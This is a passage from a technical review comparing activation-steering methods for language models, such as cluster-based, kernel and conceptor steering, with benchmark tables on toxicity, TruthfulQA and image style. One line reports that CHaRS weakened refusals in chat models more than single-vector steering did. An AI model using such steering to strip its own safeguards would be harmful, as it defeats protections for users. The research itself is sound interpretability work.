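| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the sparse autoencoder on all eight tasks, but the gain did not always come from having several regions. A single factor analyzer with the same number of factors matched the mixture on the three geographic variables but reached only 35% accuracy on answer position in both models. When the mixture used only the centres of its regions, without the directions inside them, its accuracy on answer position in Gemma fell from 80% to 39%.

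These results suggest that answer position varies along different directions in different regions, but they do not show that several regions are needed to capture it. DAS reached about 92% with one linear subspace per layer, so the single factor analyzer probably failed because it was trained without labels and found the wrong subspace.

### Steering toward a region's centre

A region's centre is a location in activation space, not a displacement like a difference of means, so Shafran and colleagues steered by moving each activation $h$ part of the way to a centre $m$, replacing $h$ with $(1-\alpha)h + \alpha m$. When they instead added a multiple of the centre to the activation, the score roughly halved in one layer of Gemma. Their baselines included the difference of means, computed from 72 texts with each concept and 72 neutral ones.

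Each method steered continuations of "I think that" toward 250 concepts, and a language model rated how clearly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The mixtures beat sparse autoencoders and the difference of means in most settings, and in Gemma they roughly doubled the median score, though their text was slightly less fluent. Prompting did better than the mixtures, as did ReFT-r1, which uses a single direction trained on labelled examples.

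The comparison with the difference of means is hard to interpret because the two methods had different targets. Each mixture centre had to produce the theme of its own region, while the difference of means had to produce concepts taken from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. Broad themes such as film genres may be easier to produce. The methods also changed the activations in different ways, so the gain may come from moving activations toward a location rather than from the mixture.

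Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, gave all methods the same six concepts, including animals, countries and days of the week. They sampled points from each method's description of a concept and moved activations toward those points. The score, from 0 to 2, combines expression of the concept, fluency, relevance to the prompt and variety. These are the averages for Gemma 3 1B:

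| Description of the concept | Score |
|---|---|
| One difference-of-means direction | 1.04 |
| Random points around the concept's mean | 1.39 |
| One component of a mixture of factor analyzers | 1.40 |
| Subspace of differences between subtypes, centred on the concept's mean | 1.59 |

In this model, random points around the mean did as well as the mixture component, so much of the gain comes from the location of the centre. In the three larger models, random points did substantially worse, so the directions around the centre also matter. The best description combines a suitable centre with several differences of means, such as the difference between the averages for cats and dogs.

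The test put the single difference of means at a disadvantage. Appapogu and colleagues describe sampling from a zero-centred Gaussian along each direction, so about half of the samples would point away from the concept. They avoided adding a vector, the usual method, because it often produced the same few examples of a concept.

The mixture failed on days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 0.32 compared with 1.39 for the difference of means, but it did better than the difference of means on this concept in the other three models. Appapogu and colleagues trained the mixtures on general text and then chose one component for each concept, so a poor choice of component could explain the failure.

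### Concept activation regions

With labelled examples, a researcher can draw a boundary around one concept without mapping the whole space. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) proposed this in *Concept Activation Regions* as an alternative to concept activation vectors for deep neural networks in general. Walker (2024) remarked in *Concept Boundary Vectors* that researchers seldom test whether one vector can capture most of a concept.

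Crabbé and van der Schaar consider a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last hidden layer has to make these four classes linearly separable, but training doesn't require it to separate striped animals from plain ones. Tigers and zebras may lie at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two. This is the earlier four-point example, in which the difference of means is zero.

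Their method measures whether an activation lies closer to examples with the concept or to examples without it. If $\kappa$ is a function that decreases with distance, and each class has $N$ examples, the concept density is

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \kappa(h, h_i^+) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \kappa(h, h_j^-).$$

In the four-point example, with $\kappa(a,b) = e^{-\|a-b\|^2/2}$, the density is 0.37 at both "present" points and −0.37 at both "absent" ones, so its sign classifies all four correctly. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a support vector classifier with a function like $\kappa$. The classifier's boundary can be curved, and it does not have to store every example.

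Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and 200 species of birds, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The curved boundaries classified new examples substantially more accurately than linear ones, especially in the later layers. They attribute the larger gap there to these layers having fewer dimensions, which makes the examples harder to separate with a linear boundary.

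Each method also gives a score for how strongly a class is associated with a concept. Across the three datasets, the correlations between this score and the share of the class that has the concept according to human labels were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 for regions, and 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for vectors. This comparison favours regions because their score is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region, which directly estimates the share from human labels. The score for vectors instead measures how often a small step along the vector would raise the network's prediction for the class.

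A linear boundary is sometimes enough to recognize a concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar studied a network trained on records of 171,942 men to predict deaths from prostate cancer. They looked inside it for the five grades that doctors use to judge how likely the cancer is to spread. The network did not receive these grades as inputs, but linear classifiers recognized them with 90–100% accuracy.

### Conceptors

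A conceptor is a filter that keeps the directions in which a set of activations varies most and shrinks the others. Herbert Jaeger introduced it in 2014. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations around a centre $c$, the conceptor is

$$C(\Sigma) = \Sigma(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

and it replaces an activation $h$ with $c + C(h - c)$. A direction with variance $r$ keeps a share $r/(r+\lambda)$ of its length. If $\lambda = 1$, a variance of 9 gives a share of 0.9 and a variance of 0.25 gives a share of 0.2. LDA does the opposite and gives less weight to directions with high variance within the classes.

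Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, studied conceptors fitted to two opposite classes together, such as positive and negative sentiment. They proved that such a conceptor is the sum of three parts. Suppose the classes are equally large and have covariances $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$, with average $\Sigma$. Then the pooled conceptor is

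$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}C(\Sigma_+) + \tfrac{1}{2}C(\Sigma_-)}_{\text{average filter}} + \underbrace{b\, w_\lambda w_\lambda^\top}_{\text{mean separation}} + \underbrace{C(\Sigma) - \tfrac{1}{2}C(\Sigma_+) - \tfrac{1}{2}C(\Sigma_-)}_{\text{covariance shape}},$$

where $b$ is a positive number and $w_\lambda = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}v$ is the regularised discriminant direction from the previous section. The difference of means $v$ therefore enters the conceptor only after a correction for spread. The third part is zero when both classes have the same covariance.

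For example, let $v = (4, 0)$ and $\lambda = 1$. Both classes have a horizontal variance of 1, but their vertical variances are 8 and 0. The table shows the share of each direction that the filter keeps.

| Part | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Average filter | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Mean separation | 0.33 | 0 |
| Covariance shape | 0 | 0.36 |
| Pooled conceptor | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested the filter's parts on sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression in five models. They left out one group of texts at a time, such as reviews from one domain or tweets on one political topic, and measured how well a conceptor fitted to the other groups reproduced the omitted group's difference of means. The full filter had the lowest error for every concept in every model.

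A filter that keeps a larger share of every direction will usually reproduce any vector better, and the second and third parts can only increase what the filter keeps. A fairer comparison used exactly 20 directions and kept each in full. The pooled conceptor's directions still captured more of the omitted difference in 251 of 270 comparisons, by 10.6 percentage points on average.

Much of the advantage of pooled filters over filters fitted to one class comes from the difference between the class means. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues centred each filter on its own data, 20 pooled directions beat 20 directions from the positive class in all 15 combinations of model and concept. When the filters shared a centre, which lets a one-class filter keep that class's offset, the pooled directions won in only four of the 15.

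Keeping extra directions preserves more of each activation but does not necessarily help identify the concept. Keeping 20 directions instead of one raised the share of squared length that the filter kept by 7 to 15 percentage points. But the mean-separation part alone was better than the 20 pooled directions at predicting which of the two classes an activation belonged to in 25 of 30 conditions. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues caution that the retained variation may reflect topic or wording.

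They also steered text generation and had a language model judge whether the steered text expressed the target more strongly than unsteered text. The full conceptor won 47% of comparisons and a conceptor with one direction won 50%, while three methods based on means won 12% to 14%. Simple prompting won 74%. Since one direction did as well as the full conceptor, the advantage over the difference of means does not come from keeping several directions. It may come from the choice of direction or from the use of a filter.

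Like QDA, a conceptor cannot represent separate clusters within a class, because it depends only on means and covariances.

### Curved representations

Some researchers argue that certain concepts lie on continuous curves or surfaces, which clusters only approximate. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular representations of the days of the week and months of the year, and shows that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them to answer questions such as which day is two days after Monday. The average of points spread evenly around a circle is the circle's centre, which is far from all of them.

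In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that varies continuously. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. As the distribution's mean varied from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations followed a smooth curve. Linear probes could tell nearby means apart, but a probe trained at one end of the curve worked less and less well toward the other end.

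Sarfati and colleagues steered along a straight line, adding part of the difference of means between 300 and 700 to move the prediction to 500. The predicted mean reached 500, but the predictions became much more spread out than intended. Steering along the fitted curve kept the spread closer to 100. The problem arises between the endpoints, because adding the whole difference of means moves the centre of the first class onto the centre of the second.

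The size of this error depends on how sharply the curve bends. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between two points a quarter-turn apart is 0.29 from the curve, and the curved path is 11% longer than the straight one. *PersonaManifold* (2026) uses this length ratio to predict when a curved path will help in steering between personas. The two paths nearly coincide when the ratio is close to 1. When it is high, the straight path crosses regions without any observed activations. In artificial data, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the advantage of its curved method grew with both curvature and steering strength.

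A mixture can approximate a curve with a chain of short, nearly straight pieces. If seven points are evenly spaced on the circle, the straight lines between neighbours stay within 0.10 of it. With 20 points, they stay within 0.012. More components always improve the fit, so the best number depends on the accuracy a researcher needs and is not a measure of how many natural groups exist.

Researchers have to examine the space between the known points to tell a curve from a ring of clusters. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that steering along a fitted curve changed behaviour smoothly, while steering in a straight line produced sudden jumps. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that for weekdays this smoothness depends on the layer. Moving activations steadily around the weekday circle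 changed the output smoothly near the end of Llama 3.1 8B, but at layer 2 the output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

Neither the time of day nor uncertainty between two days filled the gaps between days on the circle. Time of day was a candidate because a late hour on Monday is closer to Tuesday, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the circle's plane. Moving activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step along a direction for "late" changed it by about an hour. Sentences expressing uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved activations toward the circle's centre but kept them close to one day's direction.

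For weekdays, seven clusters therefore describe the activations better than a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays take only seven values, so continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently. Steering results on weekdays do not clearly favour a curve either. In MAxBench, a curve through the weekday centres scored 1.93 in Gemma 3 27B, 1.71 in Llama and 1.73 in Qwen, while the best flat subspaces scored 1.84, 1.81 and 1.72.

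### Choosing components and avoiding topics

The tests for separate clusters described earlier can show whether a small mixture is justified, but they help little in choosing between 1,000 and 32,000 components. The best number also depends on the criterion. In the later Gemma layer, the reconstruction error of Shafran and colleagues' mixtures on new activations fell from 5.43 with 1,000 components to 4.68 with 8,000 and 4.48 with 32,000. However, adding components did not consistently improve steering. Starting with centres from k-means, random activations or random noise also led to differently spaced regions.

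A larger problem is that the components may represent topics and words instead of the concept. An unlabelled mixture describes whatever varies most, and many of the regions in Gemma correspond to single words. To detect a concept with such a mixture, a researcher could find the share $q_k$ of training examples in each component that have the concept, then score a new activation by

$$s(x) = \sum_k R_k(x)\, q_k.$$

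Suppose one component contains statements about geography, another contains statements about chemistry, and half of each are true. Every activation would then score 0.5, so the mixture could not distinguish true statements from false ones, even though it would fit the data well. The difference of means might still distinguish them, because a topic that is equally common in both classes cancels out in the subtraction.

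Matched pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without, are a simple way to check whether the mixture components represent the concept. If both texts in a pair usually fall into the same component, the components represent something else. They may still be useful as subtypes, each with its own difference of means.

Gupta and colleagues used matched texts to remove the effect of context. They took nearly 50,000 web page excerpts that ended in a weekday and made versions of each with all seven days. In the original excerpts, activations for the same day were typically 0.65 times the circle's radius from their centre, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. After they subtracted the average activation across each excerpt's seven versions, the typical distance from the centre fell to 0.23 radii and seven distinct clusters appeared.

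The components of a mixture fitted to the original activations could easily have corresponded to different contexts instead of different days. But context shifted all seven days by roughly the same amount, so the displacement from Monday to Tuesday stayed similar across contexts. The difference between the two days' means can therefore approximate this displacement well, even though the activations for each day are widely scattered.

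## Steering that depends on where an activation lies

If a concept shifts some activations differently from others, a steering method can choose a separate steering vector for each one. Several methods from 2026 do this by comparing the activation with clusters or stored examples. Researchers have tested one of them, CHaRS, and found that with its released settings, it steers almost exactly like the difference of means.

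### CHaRS step by step

Abdullaev and colleagues derive concept heterogeneity-aware representation steering (CHaRS) from a model in which each class is a mixture of Gaussians. The method has four steps, given here in the notation of the cluster-weighting identity.

1. K-means divides each class into $k$ clusters, with centres $a_i$ and $b_j$ and shares $p_i$ and $q_j$.
2. A transport plan $\pi_{ij}$ pairs the "absent" clusters with the "present" ones.
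3. The plan gives each "absent" cluster a displacement $D_i$ toward the centres it goes to.
4. Each new activation moves along a mixture of these displacements, in which nearby clusters count for more.

The plan comes from entropic optimal transport, which minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\|a_i-b_j\|^2+\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\log\pi_{ij}$$

over all tables whose rows sum to $p_i$ and whose columns sum to $q_j$. The first term favours short moves, and the second favours spreading each cluster over several destinations. To solve the problem, the Sinkhorn algorithm starts from a table with entries $e^{-\|a_i-b_j\|^2/\varepsilon}$ and alternately rescales its rows and columns until both have the right sums.

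In an earlier example, "absent" clusters at (0, 0) and (10, 0) held 70% and 30% of the examples, and their counterparts lay at (0, 4) and (14, 0). The squared distances from each "absent" centre to each counterpart centre are 16, 196, 116 and 16. The released code sets $\varepsilon$ to the median of these distances, which is 66 here.

| $\varepsilon$ | Share of the larger cluster that goes to its counterpart | Displacement of the larger cluster | Displacement of the smaller cluster |
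|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | (0, 4) | (4, 0) |
| 66 | 93% | (0.97, 3.72) | (1.74, 0.65) |
| Very large | 70% | (4.2, 2.8) | (−5.8, 2.8) |

A small $\varepsilon$ recovers the true displacements here, but a very large one sends both clusters to the same point, the mean of the "present" class.

The mixture in the fourth step uses the routing weights

$$w_i(x)=\frac{p_i\,e^{-\|x-a_i\|^2/(\sigma h(x))}}{\sum_l p_l\,e^{-\|x-a_l\|^2/(\sigma h(x))}},$$

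where $h(x)$ is the median squared distance from the activation $x$ to the centres and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. CHaRS replaces $x$ with $x+\alpha\sum_i w_i(x)D_i$. The weights play the role of the responsibilities in a mixture model but require no covariance matrices. Abdullaev and colleagues also tried giving each cluster its own variance in every coordinate, which did not improve steering.

### Toxicity and image style

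To reduce toxic text, CHaRS moves activations from the toxic class to the non-toxic one. Abdullaev and colleagues compared it with Linear-AcT, a method by Rodríguez and colleagues that shifts and rescales each coordinate separately. They did not include the plain difference of means in this test. Both methods steered every layer in turn while the models continued 1,000 prompts. The table gives the share of continuations that a classifier labeled toxic and the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower perplexity means better prediction.

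| Model | Toxic, unsteered | Toxic, Linear-AcT | Toxic, CHaRS | Perplexity, Linear-AcT | Perplexity, CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.93% | 0.67% | 0.53% | 14.62 | 15.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.80% | 1.93% | 1.23% | 9.32 | 9.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.43% | 1.80% | 1.03% | 10.36 | 10.61 |

CHaRS left less toxicity in all three models, but it also raised perplexity more and scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test. The methods were not compared at equal side effects, so part of the gain may come from stronger steering. In Gemma, the difference in toxicity is one or two texts per thousand. Makarov points out that Rodríguez and colleagues had already reported 0.54% for Mean-AcT, which simply adds the difference of means at every layer.

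Abdullaev and colleagues steered the image generator FLUX.1 toward a "cyberpunk" or "sketch" style, using 512 captions with and without style descriptions. They compared the methods over a range of steering strengths. For each method, they plotted how well the images showed the cyberpunk style against how well they still matched their captions, so this comparison accounts for a side effect of steering. CHaRS achieved more style for the same loss of content. However, the automatic measure of content is only a loose check, and in one example the horses in a street scene turned into cars.

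The researchers also showed 44 people pairs of images. For the sketch style, participants preferred CHaRS in 79% of choices about style and 63% of choices about content. For cyberpunk, they preferred it in 54% and 60% respectively, though the 54% is only 1.3 of the reported standard deviations above an even split.

CHaRS also weakened refusals in chat models somewhat more than single-vector steering did.

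### Equivalence at the released settings

In October 2026, Makarov compared CHaRS with the difference of means in Gemma 2 2B and IBM's Granite 3.1 2B. Makarov computed the maps from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic online comments, and had the models continue 3,000 prompts that contained toxic language.

A test may fail to detect a significant difference simply because it has too little data. Makarov therefore set margins in advance, 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity, and counted two methods as equivalent only if the 90% interval for their relative difference lay entirely within the margin. Makarov used the released code at every layer to compare CHaRS with Mean-AcT in both models, at two strengths and on both measures. All eight comparisons met this criterion. The largest difference in toxicity was 3.1%, in favour of Mean-AcT, and no difference in perplexity exceeded 0.3%.

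In a separate test that steered only one layer, CHaRS and the difference of means produced identical continuations for about half of the prompts at strength 2.

The routing weights explain this result. By the cluster-weighting identity, the push on an activation differs from the difference of means $v$ by

$$\sum_i w_i(x)D_i - v=\sum_i \big(w_i(x)-p_i\big)D_i.$$

The pairing of clusters therefore matters only if the routing weights differ from the cluster sizes, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ limits how much they can differ. Among the half of the clusters nearest to an activation, the largest exponential factor is at most $e^{1/\sigma}$ times the smallest. This limit is about 2.7 at the released setting of $\sigma=1$ and about 22,000 at $\sigma=0.1$.

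For example, suppose four clusters hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the examples, and their squared distances from an activation are 95, 100, 100 and 110.

| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | Weight of the 40% cluster | 30% cluster | 20% cluster | 10% cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.2% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 29.7% | 19.8% | 8.9% |
| 0.1 | 55.1% | 25.1% | 16.7% | 3.1% |

The weights were similarly flat for real activations at the released settings. For a typical token, the largest exponential factor was 1.11 to 1.29 times the smallest, and moving 1.6% to 2.6% of the total weight between clusters would have made the weights match the cluster sizes. The average push differed from $v$ by at most 2.7% of its length.

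The weights are nearly equal because the released code clusters activations averaged over whole texts but steers single tokens. The averages lie close together, and a single token lies far from all of them. The distance from the typical token to the toxic mean was 1.8 to 3.6 times the distance between the two farthest-apart centres, so the token was nearly the same distance from all four centres.

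Makarov did not test the two larger models in which CHaRS had shown bigger gains over Linear-AcT. The equivalence also depends on how the researcher computes the map. When Makarov used the last token of each comment instead of the average, CHaRS at the same settings left 34% less toxicity in Granite at strength 3 than the difference of means did.

### A selective version

Makarov then built a version whose pushes could differ from $v$. It grouped about 30,000 individual tokens per class into 32 clusters, with a narrow bandwidth of 0.1 and a small $\varepsilon$. The pushes varied about 25 times as much between tokens as with the released settings. Even so, the highest-weighted cluster received only about a third of the total weight on average.

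At strength 3, difference-of-means steering removed 85% of the toxicity in Gemma and 76% in Granite. The selective version left 37% to 39% less toxicity than difference-of-means steering did in Gemma, and 51% to 61% less in Granite, depending on the random initialization of k-means. In one set of runs, switching to the selective version reduced the number of continuations that the classifier rated as probably toxic from 50 to 26 out of 3,000 in Gemma, and from 128 to 30 in Granite. At strength 1, the two methods did not differ significantly.

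The advantage is less certain under other classifiers. The main classifier, toxic-bert, was trained on the same collection of comments that Makarov used to compute the maps, so steering may remove exactly what toxic-bert detects. The table shows toxicity relative to steering with the difference of means at equal strength, and includes a control that the next part describes.

| Method and classifier | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
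|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective, toxic-bert | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% |
| Selective, offensive language | −3% | −9% | −7% | −18% |
| Selective, ToxiGen | −12% | −21% | −28% | −56% |
| Control, toxic-bert | −22% | −30% | −14% | −29% |
| Control, offensive language | −7% | −8% | −5% | −8% |
| Control, ToxiGen | −25% | −25% | −15% | −25% |

In Granite, all three classifiers confirmed the selective version's advantage at both strengths. In Gemma, the offensive-language classifier confirmed it only at strength 3, and ToxiGen, which targets implicit hate speech, showed no significant difference.

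The selective version also made the text somewhat less fluent at equal strength. In Granite at strength 3, median perplexity was 17% higher than with the difference of means. Makarov therefore compared the methods at equal toxicity, running the difference of means at strengths of about 3.7 in Gemma and 4.4 in Granite. The selective version then had 7% lower perplexity in Gemma and 12.5% lower in Granite. The differences were 5% and 6% when a commercial model judged toxicity instead.

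The clusters mostly reflect a token's role rather than the comment's topic. Most of the largest clusters contain function words and other frequent words, and those with the longest displacements contain profanity, slurs and garbled strings. Along $v$, the selective version pushed words typical of toxic comments about as strongly as the difference of means did, but it pushed function words and punctuation 11% to 17% less. It also pushed each token perpendicular to $v$, in a way specific to that token.

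Narrow routing makes the choice of $\varepsilon$ much more important. When Makarov set $\varepsilon$ to the median squared distance, as in the released code, the selective version produced broken text at strength 3. The earlier example suggests this happened because a very large $\varepsilon$ moves the smaller cluster's activations most of the way toward the other cluster, which may remove information unrelated to the concept. Makarov proposes a similar explanation but did not test it.

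### The nearly constant control

The selective version's advantage does not yet show that steering has to vary by token. Makarov also tested a map with the same clusters and pairing but a very wide bandwidth and no weighting by cluster size. Each of the 32 displacements then counts about equally, so every token receives nearly the same vector. At strengths 2 and 3, this control left 14% to 30% less toxicity than the difference of means.

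The control differs from $v$ because it gives small clusters as much weight as large ones. In the earlier two-cluster example, equal weighting gives (2, 2) instead of (1.2, 2.8). Part of the control's advantage comes from pushing farther along the direction of $v$, by about 10% in Gemma and 4% in Granite. If toxicity had kept falling at the rate seen between strengths 2 and 3, this extra distance alone would have reduced toxicity at strength 3 by about 17% in Gemma and 5% in Granite. The rest of the advantage probably comes from the change of direction.

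In Gemma at strength 2, the control left less toxicity than the selective version according to all three classifiers, although the gap between them was not significant under toxic-bert. In Granite at strength 3, the selective version clearly did better than the control, by an amount equal to 32% of the toxicity left by the difference of means. But the two maps differ in both bandwidth and cluster weighting, so even this result does not isolate the effect of treating tokens differently.

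A cleaner control would give every token the selective version's average push. Makarov did not run this control or try simpler pairings, such as matching each toxic cluster with its nearest non-toxic one. It is therefore unclear whether the gain requires either several displacements or optimal transport.

### Matching clusters in attention heads

An attention block has several parallel heads, each producing its own short vector. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) clusters these vectors. For each head, it divides the "present" and "absent" examples into the same number of clusters, between two and six, and pairs each "present" cluster with a different "absent" one. CHaRS favors short displacements, whereas IDEEA chooses the pairing whose displacements have the highest average cosine similarity with one another. With six clusters in each group, there are 720 possible pairings, few enough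 to check them all.

While the model runs, IDEEA picks one displacement for each head instead of mixing several. One version picks the displacement of the nearest cluster. The other picks the displacement with the smallest component perpendicular to the current activation, to change the activation's direction as little as possible. Both versions steer only the heads where a linear probe detects the concept best.

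The main test used open-ended answers to TruthfulQA questions. Its score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by always replying "I have no comment". Two of the baselines, contrastive activation addition (CAA) and inference-time intervention (ITI), are difference-of-means methods. ITI adds a separate vector in each head. A third, SEA, projects activations onto directions associated with the concept. The table gives the results for IDEEA's smallest-perpendicular version.

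| Model | Unsteered | ITI | CAA | SEA | IDEEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Wang and colleagues report that IDEEA improves on the unsteered models by an average of 34%, compared with 16% for ITI and 17% for SEA. About half of the 34% comes from Gemma 2 2B, whose unsteered score was very low. The average scores are 0.75 for IDEEA, 0.71 for SEA and 0.66 for both ITI and CAA.

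On three other tasks in Llama 3 8B, the better of IDEEA's two versions beat both difference-of-means methods, though which version was better depended on the task. For turning left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones, the success rates were 51% for IDEEA, 46% for CAA and 37% for ITI. For safe replies to malicious prompts, the nearest-cluster version reached 85%, while the other version and ITI both reached 79%.

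These comparisons did not match the methods on steering strength or side effects. Wang and colleagues tuned each method separately, using cross-validation on TruthfulQA to keep test questions out of the tuning. The TruthfulQA score does not measure fluency or performance on unrelated tasks.

IDEEA also lacks a control like Makarov's. Wang and colleagues state that the average of the paired displacements equals the difference of means, but this is generally true only when the clusters are equal in size. Otherwise the average gives small clusters too much weight, as in Makarov's control, and a constant vector built from the same clusters might produce some of the gain over ITI.

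The evidence that the clusters are natural groups is also weak. When Wang and colleagues dropped the one-to-one pairing and used the nearest cluster of each class, the average score fell by 0.033. When they also used the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters for each head and class, it fell by another 0.041. They conclude that the fixed structure protects the method from noise in the clustering. If the benefit came from finding natural groups, choosing the number of clusters from the data should have helped, although the silhouette score is an unreliable way to choose it.

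### Following a kernel score

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) steers without clusters. It scores each activation with the concept density from concept activation regions, which compares the activation's average similarity to the "present" examples with its average similarity to the "absent" ones. A kernel function $\kappa$ measures similarity. Steering moves the activation a fixed distance in the direction that raises the score fastest, usually in a single step.

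With a Gaussian kernel, $\kappa(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, this direction is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\kappa(x,h_i^+)(h_i^+-x)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_j\kappa(x,h_j^-)(h_j^--x)\right].$$

Every "present" example attracts the activation and every "absent" example repels it, with weights that depend on distance. With a dot-product kernel, the steering direction is exactly $v$.

Kernel steering can work where the difference of means is zero. In the earlier four-point example, the "present" activations were (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the "absent" ones were (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With $\sigma=1$, the steering direction at (1, −0.8) is (−0.11, 0.24), mostly up toward (1, 1). At (0.8, −1) it is (−0.24, 0.11), mostly left toward (−1, −1). However, the score only leads toward nearby "present" examples, which may not be the activation's own counterpart.

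The bandwidth $\sigma$ matters here, as it does in CHaRS. If all the weights equal $\kappa$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the direction becomes $\kappa v/\sigma^2$, which is parallel to the difference of means. A common default sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between examples. In the earlier example of two well-separated clusters in 4,096 dimensions, the weights would then typically differ by less than 1% between the clusters, though the weights are less uniform in real activations.

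Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues tested six behaviours from the contrastive activation addition datasets, with a system message discouraging each one. For each behaviour, they used 50 questions to choose every method's layer, strength and other settings, and another 50 for testing. The table shows the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour and the average score on five tests of general ability.

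| Method | Behaviour, Gemma 2 9B | General ability, Gemma 2 9B | Behaviour, Mistral 7B | General ability, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 21.8% | 71.7 | 31.7% | 69.7 |
| Difference of means | 80.5% | 59.0 | 66.3% | 58.8 |
| CHaRS | 84.4% | 59.7 | 65.8% | 58.2 |
| Gaussian kernel | 82.5% | 58.7 | 70.5% | 62.6 |
| Best kernel on validation questions | 83.9% | 56.5 | 81.3% | 62.3 |

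The researchers measured side effects here but did not equalise them across methods. In Mistral, kernel steering changed behaviour more than the difference of means did and reduced general ability less. This is good evidence for it in that model, although almost half of its gain came from one behaviour, a preference for immediate rewards. In Gemma, the gain was small and came with a 2.5-point loss of general ability.

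These results also compare CHaRS with the difference of means again, this time with a tuned bandwidth. CHaRS was 3.9 percentage points better in Gemma and 0.5 points worse in Mistral. In Gemma, it would also have done slightly worse without its large gain on accepting correction by humans.

In a test on refusals, Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues chose each method's strength under the same limit on how much it could raise perplexity on harmless text. Kernel steering then had a larger effect than the difference of means in two of three models and the same effect in the third. In image generation, kernel steering produced more of the cyberpunk style than Mean-AcT at most strength settings, and its images still matched the captions. However, the same strength setting may not move activations equally far in both methods.

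### Steering after a random projection

HiDRA, the method in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, uses a nonlinear transformation instead of following a score. It multiplies each activation by a random matrix to get a longer vector, often with 8,192 coordinates. It then applies a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant such as 0.5. HiDRA computes a difference of means from these transformed vectors, adds it to the transformed activation, and then reverses both operations.

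The transformed means can differ even when the original means are equal. Suppose the "absent" activations are −1 and 1 and the "present" ones are −3 and 3, so both classes have a mean of 0. With a slope of 0.5 for negative values, the activations become −0.5 and 1 for the first class and −1.5 and 3 for the second, and the means become 0.25 and 0.75.

The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the transformed difference separates the classes at least as well as the original one. This result concerns detection and does not guarantee that the push will move an activation toward the "present" class. In the example, suppose the random matrix maps $x$ to $(x, -x)$. After the leaky ReLU, the activation 1 becomes (1, −0.5), and adding the difference of 0.5 to each coordinate gives (1.5, 0). Reversing the transformation gives 0.75, which is farther from 3 than the original 1, because undoing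 the leaky ReLU doubles any change to a negative coordinate.

When the original means differ, HiDRA's push also includes a multiple of $v$. For a slope $s$, this multiple averages $(1+s)^2/(4s)$ as long as no transformed coordinate changes sign. At the same strength setting, HiDRA therefore adds about 12% more of $v$ than steering with $v$ alone at a slope of 0.5, and about 3% more at 0.7.

On TruthfulQA, HiDRA scored 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points higher than Mean-AcT for true and informative answers in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The evaluation used only about 40 questions, so one answer changes the share of true answers by about 2.5 points. The paper reports each method's result at the best of 11 steering strengths.

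A test on six behaviours in Gemma 2 9B compared HiDRA with contrastive activation addition at the same strength settings, but did not measure side effects. When steering toward a behaviour, HiDRA made it more likely than contrastive activation addition did in five of the six cases. HiDRA did much worse on the sixth, the preference for immediate rewards, so both methods averaged a probability of 0.62. When steering away from the behaviours, HiDRA reduced the average probability to 0.14, compared with 0.23 for contrastive activation addition.

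### Choosing whether to steer

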